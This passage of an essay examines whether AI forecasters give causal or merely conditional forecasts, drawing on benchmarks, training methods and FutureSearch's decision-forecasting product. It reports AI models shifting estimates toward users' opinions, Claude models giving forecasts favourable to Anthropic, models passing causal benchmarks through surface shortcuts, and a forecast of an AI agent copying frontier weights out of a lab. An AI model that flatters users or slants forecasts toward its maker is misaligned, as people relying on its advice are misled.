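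Alexander himself doesn't trust AI forecasters' record on every question. In his July essay on Astral Codex Ten, he asked for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His own movement is putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are good. He concedes that this is "a bad look". He may still be right, but many of the decisions people want causal forecasts for are at least as unusual as this treaty.

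### What training rewards

Many AI forecasters are general models with a research procedure built around them. Developers can also train the model itself to forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* cites such work by the company Mantic, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives a simple version. A model with 14 billion parameters takes a question about a future event and outputs a probability p. The training program then looks up the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and gives the model a reward of −(p − y)², the negative Brier score. Over many questions, the program adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely.

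Most of this training uses questions that have already resolved. This is quick, but Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that the model may have seen the answers in the text it was first trained on. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by asking about events that are still open and rewarding the model once the outcome is known. After eight consecutive days of training, the model's forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions had generally improved. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that long training on outcomes can push forecasts too far towards 0% and 100%.

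*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that, with a proper scoring rule, the policy that earns the most reward also forecasts best, meaning its forecasts are closest to the probability of the observed outcome. We want this for ordinary questions, but it creates a problem for conditional ones.

Suppose the training set includes the question of whether the Democrats will win if they nominate Ocasio-Cortez, and the developers drop that question whenever the party picks Newsom. The conditional probability of 83% then gets a better average reward than the causal probability of 60%, just as it got a better Brier score, so the model learns to answer 83%.

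Adding the word "causal" to the question wouldn't change these rewards. It would make things worse, because a model trained on many questions with that label, all graded by what happened, would learn to ignore the label. Developers who want causal forecasts should therefore keep questions labeled "causal" out of the training set, or include only those where the intervention was randomly assigned.

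Training on ordinary questions doesn't have this direct effect, but it might have a weaker one. It rewards a model for treating every fact in the prompt as a clue about the rest of the world, and a causal forecast requires the model to stop doing that for one fact. Forecasters with no special training aren't entirely exempt, because their owners can test different instructions on past questions and keep whichever set predicts best, which also selects for predicting what happened.

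### No money at stake, but plenty of habits

Whether an AI forecaster's answers have stakes depends on how it is used. FutureSearch and one of Preseen's developers have also used AI to bet on Kalshi, where the exchange's interpretation of the rules matters as much as it does for any human trader. The same system can answer more freely when a customer asks for advice. Its owner could still have a bet on a related question, although most decisions about a grant or a new hire have no market.

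Things other than money also distort forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that forecasters on Metaculus inflate the probability of events that can happen early, apparently because they could be proved right sooner. A language model answering a customer gets no score, but its training has left it with tendencies that could also distort its forecasts.

The best-documented of these is sycophancy, a tendency to accommodate what the user seems to believe or want. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine current models for their best estimate of an uncertain event, with and without a mention of the user's opinion or investments. They measured how far the estimate moved towards the user's side, as a percentage of the distance it could have moved. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored lowest, at 9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest, at 35%. Those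 shifts would raise a forecast of 50% to 54.5% and 67.5% respectively. Even the smaller shift is more than half of the eight-point difference between the two nominees.

Some sycophancy may be reasonable, because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models move towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the user believes it, and move further when the source seems reliable. When a reliable source contradicts the user, they more often side with the source. So a model may partly be treating the user's opinion as evidence.

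A grantmaker who asks an AI will typically paste in the application, which may make the model too optimistic about the grant. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studies markets on whether people will achieve their own goals. Outsiders should predict this better than the person concerned, but only if they don't care about the outcome and have a track record to reason from. The paper suggests that an observer who has just read someone's hopeful plan may come to share the hope. A grant application is such a plan, and it describes what will happen with the grant in much more detail than what will happen without it. Optimism that raised both forecasts equally would cancel out of the comparison, but if it raises only the forecast with the grant, the model will overstate the grant's effect.

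A model's own preferences can also bias its forecasts. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the chance that the AI bubble will burst within five years, while mentioning an investment in one of six AI companies. All three Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic, which makes them. The gap was 6.5 points for Opus 4.7 and 2 to 3.5 points for the other two. Two GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher chance when the company was Google. A user who asks Claude about a policy that would hurt Anthropic should probably ask another company's model as well.

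A user can tell the model to set such habits aside, but it may move its answers in the requested direction without doing what the instruction meant. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked models for the chance that a project would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to about 110% on average. The paper calls this optimism, though a model that inflates whichever outcome it's asked about would get the same result. When the model was warned about optimism and told to correct for it, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of the excess. The experts in Astral Codex Ten's follow-up describe a similar failure, in which an AI asked to forecast as though it believed that AI will advance very fast raises its numbers on every question about AI without working out what the belief implies.

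### Is it still forecasting?

Some forecasters object to being asked for a policy's effect with all else held equal. They forecast by imagining several kinds of future, estimating the outcome in each, and weighting the estimates by how likely each future is. Adding a condition changes the weights. If a policy is very unlikely in normal times, supposing that it passes means supposing that the times aren't normal. Holding all else equal means imagining a future in which only the policy is different. That future will never happen, so no one can score the answer, and these forecasters hardly consider giving one to be forecasting.

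The objection is partly about wording. A causal forecast holds equal only what came before the choice and lets everything afterwards respond, including voters, rivals and markets. Such a future can happen, for example if party leaders secretly toss a coin to choose their nominee, but it rarely does because parties don't choose nominees that way.

Nobody will grade the answer when the party chooses in its usual way, but people often rely on advice they can't check afterwards. A client who settles a lawsuit on her lawyer's advice never finds out what the court would have decided. She can still have good reason to trust the lawyer, who has taken other cases to trial and seen how they ended.

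I think the lawyer's trials are good evidence because they test nearly the same judgement that the advice relies on. An AI's record on oil prices and stock market listings is more like a lawyer's record of predicting when the court will publish its rulings. It shows knowledge of the court and a sense of probability, but it doesn't test the judgement the client is paying for. The reply would be much stronger with a record on causal questions whose answers can be checked, such as the results of randomised trials.

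### What about a human adviser?

Almost all of the argument would also apply to a human forecaster paid a fixed fee. She has no bet on the resolution, she can answer the question her client meant, and her track record comes from questions that were graded. She also has similar weaknesses. She may favor answers the client likes so that she is hired again, much as developers train a model to give answers that users approve of, and years of being graded by Brier score may have taught her to think in conditional probabilities.

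One advantage of a human forecaster is that she can talk the question through with the client. Alexander counts this among the drawbacks of human forecasters, since the client has to explain at length exactly what they mean, but the conversation would also expose any confusion between the two questions.

An AI is quick and cheap to ask again. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A user can ask once as a supporter of the grant and once as a sceptic, and see how much the answer changes. This test works less well with a human adviser, who would still remember the client's first opinion when answering the second time.

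Asking an AI many questions costs little, so it is also practical to control for many confounders by asking a separate question for each combination of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to reasonably ask a person about but only adds to the cost of using an AI. The experts at the Forecasting Research Institute pointed to this method, though they weren't excited about simply prompting an AI for the causal answer. At least one company already does something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

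## Do language models tell the causal question from the conditional one?

Simply asking an AI for a causal forecast relies on the AI to recognize whether the user means the causal question or the conditional one. In FutureSearch's example of a pause on frontier AI training, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster at 62% with a pause and 8% without one.

Opus 5 gave the pause itself a 1.5% chance. Out of 10,000 possible futures, that means 150 with a pause and 9,850 without one. A disaster occurs in 93 of the 150 and 788 of the 9,850, so the overall chance of a disaster is 8.8%. According to the model's rationale, nearly all of the 150 futures with a pause would follow a severe shock, which could itself cause the damage.

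We can learn little about the pause's effect from the 62%. Suppose that 142 of the 150 futures contain a shock, that 65% of shocks lead to a disaster, and that a pause has no effect. Then 92 disasters follow a shock and perhaps one more occurs in the other eight futures, which again makes 93 of 150, or 62%. Yet the causal forecast would be 8.8% with or without a pause. The 62% could also arise if the pause does some good, for example if 80% of those shocks would have led to a disaster without it.

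So 62% is the right number for an insurer who has just heard that Congress passed a pause, but a poor guide for a senator deciding how to vote. FutureSearch's author thinks the forecast is well reasoned and the problem lies in the question, which seems right.

We can't infer from one published example how often users get the wrong kind of answer. FutureSearch chose the example to explain a product and asked explicitly for P(B|A). It doesn't show which probability users would get if they asked what will happen "if the US legislates a pause" without specifying which one they want.

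To answer the causal version well, a model has to recognise that the user wants the effect of a pause, know what else influences both pauses and disasters, and estimate the size of the effect. Opus 5's rationale is evidence only that it knew about an important confounder.

### Textbook problems and their shortcuts

The best-known test of causal reasoning in language models is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Each computer-generated word problem states which variables influence which, gives some probabilities, and ends with a yes-or-no question about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 originally got 62.0% right and GPT-3.5 got 52.2%, which is little better than guessing.

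Jin and colleagues also created Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can work out which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that 17 early models scored close to random guessing. Training on examples helped a lot, but the improvement was fragile. In *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a trained version of GPT-3 reached an F1 score of 86%, which fell to 47% when the researchers changed the variable names. F1 combines how many of the true causal claims a model finds with how often its claims are right.

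Newer models do much better on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that current reasoning models regularly score above 90%. They doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because the program that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. Many questions about interventions give the probability of an outcome with and without some condition, then ask whether bringing about the condition would make the outcome more likely. A model can get nearly all of these right by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease".

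This shortcut amounts to comparing conditional probabilities. In the invented election, a model using it would compare 83% with 53% and recommend Ocasio-Cortez. A high score on such questions therefore can't show that a model distinguishes a causal question from a conditional one.

Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it answered 87% of them correctly. When they removed the background conditions and the description of what influences what from the questions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a comparable benchmark with similar phrasing.

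Jin and colleagues had tried to rule out shortcuts by replacing the nouns with nonsense words. This hardly changed the scores, but it left the numbers in the same order. Clarke and colleagues think models most likely learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. Outsiders can't check this for commercial models, and some of the improvement may be real. Still, a model that does almost as well without the causal diagram can't be relying on it much.

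### Recognising that a causal answer is wanted

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model answers the wrong question. The benchmark contains 5,147 cases in ten fields, including medicine, economics and law. Each case is a short story about some evidence, followed by a causal claim. The evidence may come from a sound design, such as a randomised trial, or contain a trap, such as a confounder or an effect that the claim mistakes for the cause. If a trap leaves the matter open, the model should identify it, ask for the missing information and decline to endorse the claim until it gets an answer.

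Geng and colleagues use "rung collapse" to mean answering a question about an intervention or a counterfactual with evidence of association only. The rungs are those of Pearl's ladder, which goes from seeing to doing to imagining. On these cases, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* reports a collapse rate of 17.3% for GPT-3.5 and 12.5% for GPT-4. Both models are old, but Geng and colleagues report that some collapse remains as models get larger.

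Another failure should worry users of forecasts more. A model sometimes identifies a confounder but still concludes that the causal claim is probably true. Opus 5's forecast for the pause looks similar, because its rationale discusses shocks but its number doesn't remove their influence. However, the pause question was about a conditional probability. In a causal forecast, the same approach would be an error, and a reader who checked only that the rationale mentioned the confounder would miss it.

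CausalT5k rewards caution, whereas a forecaster has to give a number even when the evidence is incomplete. Its stories also contain everything needed to judge the claim, and the word "cause" or a similar one signals what kind of claim to examine. A model could therefore do well on CausalT5k and still misread a forecasting question that begins with "if".

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that current models can distinguish causal from conditional questions. The researchers built simulated worlds with 10 to 30 variables and hid the causal links from the models. A model could observe data from the world as it ordinarily runs, or set a variable and observe the result. One set of 50 yes-or-no questions included both causal questions and questions about associations, including associations that hold once another variable is known.

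Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly in at least one setup, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 right in three different setups. A model that treated every association as an effect couldn't have done that. So the best models can answer causal questions correctly when the question names the comparison clearly and they can run the relevant experiment. A forecaster asked about a pause can't run the experiment, and the comparison is clear only if the user words it clearly.

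*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the more basic skill of changing one fact in an imagined situation and then changing it back. In its measure, called double counterfactual consistency, the model answers a question, answers it again with one fact changed, and then answers a third version with the original fact restored. The first and third answers should match, whether or not they are correct.

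Lin and colleagues tried this on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, using mathematics and programming problems. On school-level word problems, most models were more accurate than consistent, which suggests that some of their correct answers came from memory. On short programs, most were more consistent than accurate, and on competition mathematics, accuracy and consistency were both low. In the failures Lin and colleagues examined, the models did not undo the change properly. Llama 3.2 3B once repeated the altered version instead of restoring the original.

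A model that can't reverse its own change shouldn't be trusted to compare two branches of a decision. But passing the test is weak evidence that a model can handle confounding. If a word problem changes the number of apples in a basket from 12 to 20, the reason for the change doesn't affect the answer. The conditional and causal answers are the same, so the test doesn't show which one the model computed. The models tested are also small, and their failures may not carry over to the much larger ones behind commercial forecasters.

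### When nobody supplies the diagram

Even if the model recognises the causal question, it has to know what influences what to answer it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes that CLadder and similar tests measure how accurately a model makes an inference when the problem statement contains the necessary information. A forecaster, however, doesn't get a diagram of everything that leads to a pause or a list of the confounders.

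In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models no diagram. They collected 744 published studies of real policies and asked models how they would measure each policy's effect. The model receives the policy, the institutional background and the aim of the research. It must choose a method, the groups to compare, the outcome and the factors to control for, and explain why the comparison would be fair. One of the studies, on government support for rural grocery shops, used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff.

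The main test used only the 74 studies published in 2025, to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. GPT-5.1 scored highest of the twelve models, at 0.578 out of 1, and Kimi K2 scored lowest, at 0.415. GPT-5.1 chose the same type of method as the original researchers only 49.3% of the time. It did better at choosing control variables, scoring 0.652. According to Shi and colleagues, models typically found the relevant policy details but failed to combine them into a coherent design. A system of several cooperating agents raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665.

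These scores probably understate the models' knowledge, because a model loses points for choosing a good method of measuring a policy's effect if the original researchers used a different one. Forecasting doesn't require designing a study, but it does require knowing why places with the policy differ from places without it. Choosing comparison groups depends on the same knowledge, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.535 on that part. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact numbers are already dated.

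In a harder part of ACED, the model must decide what to test. In one simulated greenhouse, the yield has fallen because the irrigation runs about 12 times a day when the best setting is nearly 26. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also vary with the yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. The model can adjust about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find the cause. Its answer is accepted only if it recommends a fix that recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and gives a largely correct account of the causes.

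The scores on the 50 yes-or-no questions are weak evidence of which models are good at telling the causal question from the conditional one. For those 50, the table lists each model's best result across the setups.

| Model | Yes-or-no questions correct | Repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 13% |
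| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 2% |

In some of the worlds, as in the invented election, the data make a helpful change look harmful. Opus 5.5 fixed 38% of the 60 such worlds. GPT-6 Astra fixed 56%, but it attempted only six such worlds, three times each. Across all types of world, Opus 5.5 tried a relevant control in the helpful direction only 44% of the time. The GPT-6 models did so in almost 90% of worlds, and their failures more often came from missing the right dose or a second control.

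Two features of ACED make it hard to apply these results to forecasting. ACED assigned the causal roles of the controls at random, so a model couldn't use what it knew about greenhouses. A forecaster can use what it knows about Congress, which should make its task easier. But it can't run 15 experiments on Congress, and experiments accounted for much of the success in ACED. A simple procedure that ranked the controls by correlation and tested the top few fixed nearly as many worlds as the best model.

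### Putting a number on the effect

A decision maker usually needs to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could estimate effect sizes when given the causal diagram. For each variable, the model saw the direct causes, with their units and plausible ranges, but no data. It then wrote an equation for how much the variable changes when each cause changes. The researchers compared the answers with published coefficients for seven networks, on subjects including food security, consumer spending and the wasting disease cachexia.

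They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and two Llama models, with 25 runs on each network. No model was consistently best. On one measure of distance from the published coefficients, where zero is a perfect match, GPT-5.4 scored 0.11 for food security and Gemini 0.24, but for consumer spending GPT-5.4 scored 1.96 and Gemini 1.00. The three larger models often gave different numbers when asked the same question again, even at the setting meant to make their answers most repeatable.

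Yamaoka and colleagues then added a false causal link to the spending diagram, in four versions. The errors of Gemini and both Llama models increased in every version, while GPT-5.4's error decreased each time, in one case from 1.96 to 0.90. A false link contains no information that should improve an estimate, so the decrease is hardly a sign of robustness. The published coefficients come from models fitted to data and may not match what an experiment would find. But the instability is a problem either way, and a user who asks only once won't see it.

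*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even a model with correct causal knowledge can still give wrong causal answers if it misjudges how common things are. In the invented election, suppose a model knows exactly how each candidate would do with and without a crisis but puts the chance of a crisis at 60% instead of the correct 40%. Its causal forecast rises from 60% to 70% for Ocasio-Cortez and from 68% to 77% for Newsom. Both forecasts are now badly off, but Newsom's lead shrinks only from eight points to seven, because a crisis helps both candidates by similar amounts. The comparison would suffer more if a crisis helped one of them and hurt the other.

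### The same question in both wordings

The obvious experiment is to ask the same model a few hundred real policy questions, each in both conditional and causal wording, and see whether the answers differ. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) points to a possible reason. Benchmarks with questions about what an action would lead to in a particular situation are scarce, and those the survey describes rely mostly on common-sense questions or on material from Wikipedia and news.

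The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. CausalT5k already pairs neutral cases with versions in which the user pushes back, to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer, and the same approach would work with a change of wording. Researchers wouldn't need to know the true effect of a pause. If a model's rationale mentioned the shock but the model still gave 62% and 8% when asked what a pause would cause, it would have answered the conditional question.

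## How should a request for a causal forecast be worded?

Asking an AI forecaster for "the causal effect" of a choice is too vague, because one choice can have several effects depending on what the user counts. Suppose a foundation is considering paying for a campaign that has a 30% chance of success if nobody pays for it and a 60% chance if somebody does. If the foundation declines, there is a 50% chance that another funder will step in, so the campaign's overall chance of success would be 45%.

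The grant therefore adds 30 percentage points if other funders' behaviour stays fixed, but only 15 if they respond as they really would. A public grant might also attract more donors. If that raised the chance of success with the grant to 70%, the gain would be 25 points, while an anonymous grant would still add only 15. Each number is the correct answer to a different causal question. In FutureSearch's post announcing its causal forecasts, the author admitted to having once thought that a donation had a single, well-defined effect. A donor might also plan to advise the project, which would add another effect.

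### Who acts, when, and what happens otherwise

A good request names someone and an action they can take. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive and offer someone else the job, but it can't make that person accept. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision*, a case study on Meta, deals with this by stating in its options that the named successor accepts. The options also specify that Mark Zuckerberg hands over the job "within the coming weeks" and remains chairman with his voting control unchanged, and that Meta stays independent. Without these details, the forecast might include the effects of a long search or a takeover.

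The forecast also depends on which successor the request names. It put Meta's shares after a year 3.4% higher under Larry Culp, the head of GE Aerospace, than under Zuckerberg, 4.9% lower under Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, and almost the same under an unnamed veteran. These differences were much smaller than the uncertainty (for Culp, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was −20% to +27%), but "if Zuckerberg steps down" could mean any of the three successors.

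FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* instead asked about eight boards that would either keep their chief executive or dismiss them and then look for a successor. For all eight companies, the median forecast of the share price was lower if the board dismissed the chief executive. An earlier study had found replacements who would add value at several of the same companies. FutureSearch attributes the difference to the wording, since in the earlier options the board appointed a willing successor within weeks. This is plausible, although the earlier study also looked one year ahead rather than three.

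The request also has to say what happens if the person doesn't act. In an example from FutureSearch's *Forecast*, two buyers are deciding what to offer for a house near Melbourne. With a 90-day settlement, the seller has a 59% chance of accepting $571,000 and a 48% chance of accepting $566,000. Offering $571,000 raises the chance of acceptance by 59 percentage points compared with walking away, but by only 11 compared with offering $566,000. Buyers who have already decided to bid need the comparison between the two offers.

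The option to "do nothing" also needs a definition. In the study of eight boards, keeping the chief executive meant only that the board kept them for now, so they could still leave before the three years were up. Adobe had already announced a succession, and keeping the chief executive included going ahead with it.

### The nearest world with a pause

Even when a user has specified the action and the alternative, the forecaster still has to imagine how that action came about. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something false were true. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* describes the usual account in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. On this account, "If A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the worlds closest to ours among those where A is true.

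In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to rank possible worlds by their closeness to ours. The most important criterion is that a world avoids large, widespread violations of our laws of nature. The second is that as much of its history as possible matches ours exactly, and the third is that it avoids small violations too. Rough similarity counts for little. The nearest world in which a woman drops a glass therefore has the same past as ours until just before she drops it. Then a tiny "miracle" happens, perhaps a few neurons firing differently, and her hand opens. After that, events follow the laws of nature and the glass hits the floor.

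This is close to what a causal forecast needs, because the past stays the same and the consequences follow. It also excludes what *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss, 2003) calls backtracking, which is reasoning from an event to a difference in what came before it. Lewis thought backtracking counterfactuals were usually false. One example is "If Congress paused AI training, there would have been a shock first", which Claude Opus 5 relied on to reach its 62% chance of a disaster with a pause. A causal request has to rule out such reasoning.

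For many choices, the nearest world is easy to imagine. For example, a few party leaders could change their minds the night before they pick a nominee, leaving the economy as it was. A pause on frontier AI training is harder to imagine because neither the president nor Congress wants one. The president and dozens of legislators could all change their minds at the last minute, which keeps history the same for as long as possible but takes many miracles at once. Alternatively, a single software fault could let an AI agent damage a power grid months earlier, and Congress could then act for ordinary political reasons. That takes only a tiny miracle but brings back the shock. Lewis's ranking doesn't clearly settle which world is closer, since dozens of changed minds could count as one large miracle or many small ones.

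Kment rejects Lewis's weights because of several counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to use similarity to work out which particular counterfactuals are true have attracted intense criticism, and some newer accounts use causal models instead. In a causal model, one can set the pause to "yes" without asking how it came about, but the answer may still depend on that. A pause forced on a hostile Congress would probably be badly enforced and soon repealed, while one that followed years of growing public support might last.

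The size of the effect can also depend on the initial risk, even without confounding. Suppose a pause would prevent one disaster in five. If the chance of a disaster without a pause is 8%, the pause lowers it by 1.6 percentage points. If a severe shock has already raised the chance to 80%, the pause lowers it by 16 points. The forecaster cannot learn from any theory of counterfactuals which situation the user has in mind, so the request should describe it.

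### What FutureSearch tells its forecaster

FutureSearch's decision forecasts are the best-documented attempt to build such a request into a product. The company added them after seeing a draft of Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The user provides an outcome and a list of options, and FutureSearch adds a short paragraph of instructions. The table paraphrases those instructions in order and gives the mistake each part is meant to prevent.

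| Instruction | Mistake |
|---|---|
| You are in the room with the decision maker and will influence the choice. | Treating the choice as news and working out what must have led to it |
| They are deciding soon. | Forecasting how the world will change before they decide |
| Treat each option as a separate hypothetical, all things considered. | Dividing 100% among the options, or marking one down because nobody is likely to choose it |
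| Count all later consequences, including how others react. A public grant, for example, may attract other funders. | Counting only what the money buys directly |
| Let the rest of the world respond realistically under every option. | Comparing a realistic future with the grant to a frozen one without it |
| Don't hold other people's behaviour fixed, because they may offset or amplify the decision. | Crediting the grant with something another funder would have paid for |

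Only the first two instructions do much to reduce confounding. The others mostly determine which consequences count. The paragraph has no explicit instruction against treating the choice as evidence about the world, although someone giving advice before a decision has less reason to treat it that way.

FutureSearch's documentation, *Decision*, does include this rule. One of the default assumptions is that the forecast considers what the choice would cause and not what it would reveal. But if users write their own assumptions, these replace all of the defaults. FutureSearch's sample replacement assumes a public grant, no other funder stepping in after a refusal, and a decision within the next quarter, but it omits the rule about what the choice reveals. A user who copied the sample might therefore lose the assumption that makes the forecast causal, unless FutureSearch also applies that assumption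 elsewhere.

The sample also changes which effect the user gets. In the invented campaign, a public grant adds 25 points if another funder might step in and 40 points if no one else would.

### Four conditions and what breaks them

FutureSearch doesn't give the model a causal diagram or a list of confounders. The company says the method works when a specific decision-maker supplies the context, will decide soon, and can't easily undo the decision. Grants usually meet these conditions because a single funder has the application, decides during the current round, and can't easily get the money back.

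No single person would decide to pause AI training. A forecaster who asks how hundreds of legislators would agree to a pause soon starts imagining the crisis that would persuade them.

An outsider asking about a company's chief executive lacks context that the board has. Even a little context can help a lot. FutureSearch asked how many subscribers a business would have if it didn't raise its price. With no facts about the business, the forecast's 10th to 90th percentile range was 660 to 22,000. Adding two sentences about its current subscribers and its monthly sign-ups and cancellations narrowed the range to 1,900 to 2,480.

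The Democrats will not choose their 2028 presidential nominee soon. A forecaster asked in 2026 about the choice has to imagine how the economy will change in the meantime, and may imagine a different economy for each nominee.

A board that keeps its chief executive today can dismiss them at the next meeting. If the forecaster expects this, it will predict similar outcomes whether the board keeps or replaces the chief executive today, even if replacing them matters a lot. FutureSearch raised this possibility in its study of eight boards but says it didn't see it happen.

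Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a causal forecast. For example, a foundation may be about to make an irreversible grant because it has privately learned that the project is excellent. If the model takes the grant as evidence of the project's quality, its forecast is conditional rather than causal. The conditions make this mistake less likely, but the instructions still have to rule out that inference.

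FutureSearch's *Decision* page described the tool as a way to forecast the results of a choice the user controls, but its *Forecast* page now also covers choices by competitors, regulators and governments. In one example, the tool forecasts when an AI agent will first copy the weights of a near-frontier model out of a lab's control. The median date was August 2028 with no new law and October 2029 with a law requiring incident reports, an investigator and real-time monitoring of frontier runs. FutureSearch concludes that the law "buys about thirteen and a half months". But no single person passes laws, Congress can repeal them, and a serious incident could prompt Congress to pass this one. The documentation page doesn't explain why the original conditions no longer matter.

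FutureSearch's ordinary conditional mode lets the model use everything a condition reveals about the world. The company recommends it only for conditions that nobody chooses, such as the Democrats winning the presidency in 2028. Publishing both kinds of forecast for the pause would have demonstrated the difference well.

### Eighteen grant proposals for $57

FutureSearch's main demonstration is *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. The company took 18 proposals related to AI safety and considered three donation amounts for each: nothing, an intermediate amount, and everything the project still needed. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

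The study used an outcome that could apply to very different projects: whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. For ControlAI, a group that campaigns among politicians about AI, the outcome was that 250 sitting parliamentarians would sign its public statements, counting only those from the European Parliament or the legislatures of G7 countries other than the US.

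ControlAI's chance was 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. The forecaster estimated that the group had 120 to 130 qualifying signatures and would need about four more each month for 29 months. The smaller donation would add an estimated 25 to 45 signatures. The larger one would roughly double the group's capacity outside the US and encourage other funders.

This 31-point gain was the largest in the study. The smallest was three points, for both Timaeus, a research group, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which had a 78% chance of success without the donation. FutureSearch warns that the gains don't rank the proposals by merit, because the outcomes differ in importance and the donations differ in size. AI Safety Camp, for example, gained ten points from $50,000, far more per dollar than ControlAI gained.

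A request should state when the donor will act, because a donation's effect can depend on its timing. In a forecast for the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how an AI model was trained, the chance of the outcome was 11% with no donation and 27% with the full $2.47 million. With that money, the Lab's prototypes would probably be ready between late 2027 and mid-2028, leaving outsiders little time to adopt them before the deadline. A donation made a year later would probably have raised that chance by much less.

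FutureSearch also compared its forecaster with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three of the proposals. Both got the same background and causal instructions.

| Proposal | FutureSearch, no donation | Claude Code, no donation |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 21% | 25% |
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |

Claude and FutureSearch's forecaster each did better research on one of the proposals. FutureSearch's forecaster counted only the ControlAI supporters who met the criteria, while Claude used ControlAI's own count. But only Claude found that the GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising the EU on its AI law.

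The comparison provides little information about causal forecasting. FutureSearch published Claude's figures for what would happen without a donation, but not its estimates of how much a donation would help, which is what a donor needs to know. It also didn't publish Claude's answers without the causal instructions, which could have shown whether the instructions change anything. FutureSearch says that agents without them tend to think in terms of correlation, but gives no figures.

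#### The baseline is not unconditional

FutureSearch calls the forecast for no donation an "unconditional baseline", but an unconditional forecast is an average over everything the donor might do. Suppose a donor has a 50% chance of giving ControlAI the full $1 million and otherwise gives nothing, and that the choice gives no other information about the chance of success. The unconditional chance of success is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 39% = 54.5%, while the forecast for no donation is still 39%. If the donor has only a 2% chance of giving, the unconditional forecast is 39.6%, so the distinction hardly matters for most donors, but it does matter for a foundation that almost always funds this kind of project.

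The label could also lead someone to use an ordinary forecast as the baseline, which the study of eight boards suggests would be a mistake. FutureSearch made ordinary forecasts of each company's earnings per share and expected them to be close to the forecasts for keeping the chief executive. At Intuit, the median was $26.80 in the ordinary forecast, $24.83 if the board kept the chief executive and $23.00 if it replaced them. The ordinary forecast was $1.97 higher than the forecast for keeping the chief executive, a larger gap than the $1.83 estimated effect of the replacement. At four of the eight companies, this gap was at least as large as the estimated effect.

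FutureSearch found the results reassuring because the discrepancies were small compared with the overall uncertainty about earnings, but they were not small compared with the effects the study was meant to measure. FutureSearch advises asking about every option in a single call, because forecasts from separate calls aren't on a common scale.

#### What the track record covers

FutureSearch says it is confident in the grant forecasts because its forecaster beat all the leading off-the-shelf agents in tests on thousands of other questions. Those questions, which included some from Metaculus tournaments and from FutureSearch's own benchmark of past events, could all be graded, so the results are only weak evidence that $1 million would add 31 points. Nobody will be able to check that estimate at the end of 2028 either, because ControlAI will have received only one amount of money.

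FutureSearch sells the tool and also designed and judged the comparison with Claude. It says the instructions seem, from the reasoning it has observed, to work as well as advice from a great human forecaster. That may be true, but the published evidence is mostly examples.

The study also didn't specify the donor. FutureSearch's guide *Forecast a Decision*, which has the same title as the Meta case study, contains code for running this kind of forecast on grants and notes that the published run included no context about the donor. The forecaster didn't know whether the donor announces its grants or whether other funders tend to follow its lead, even though the study counted the effects of both. A real foundation should supply these facts and run the forecasts again.

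### Rewriting a vague question

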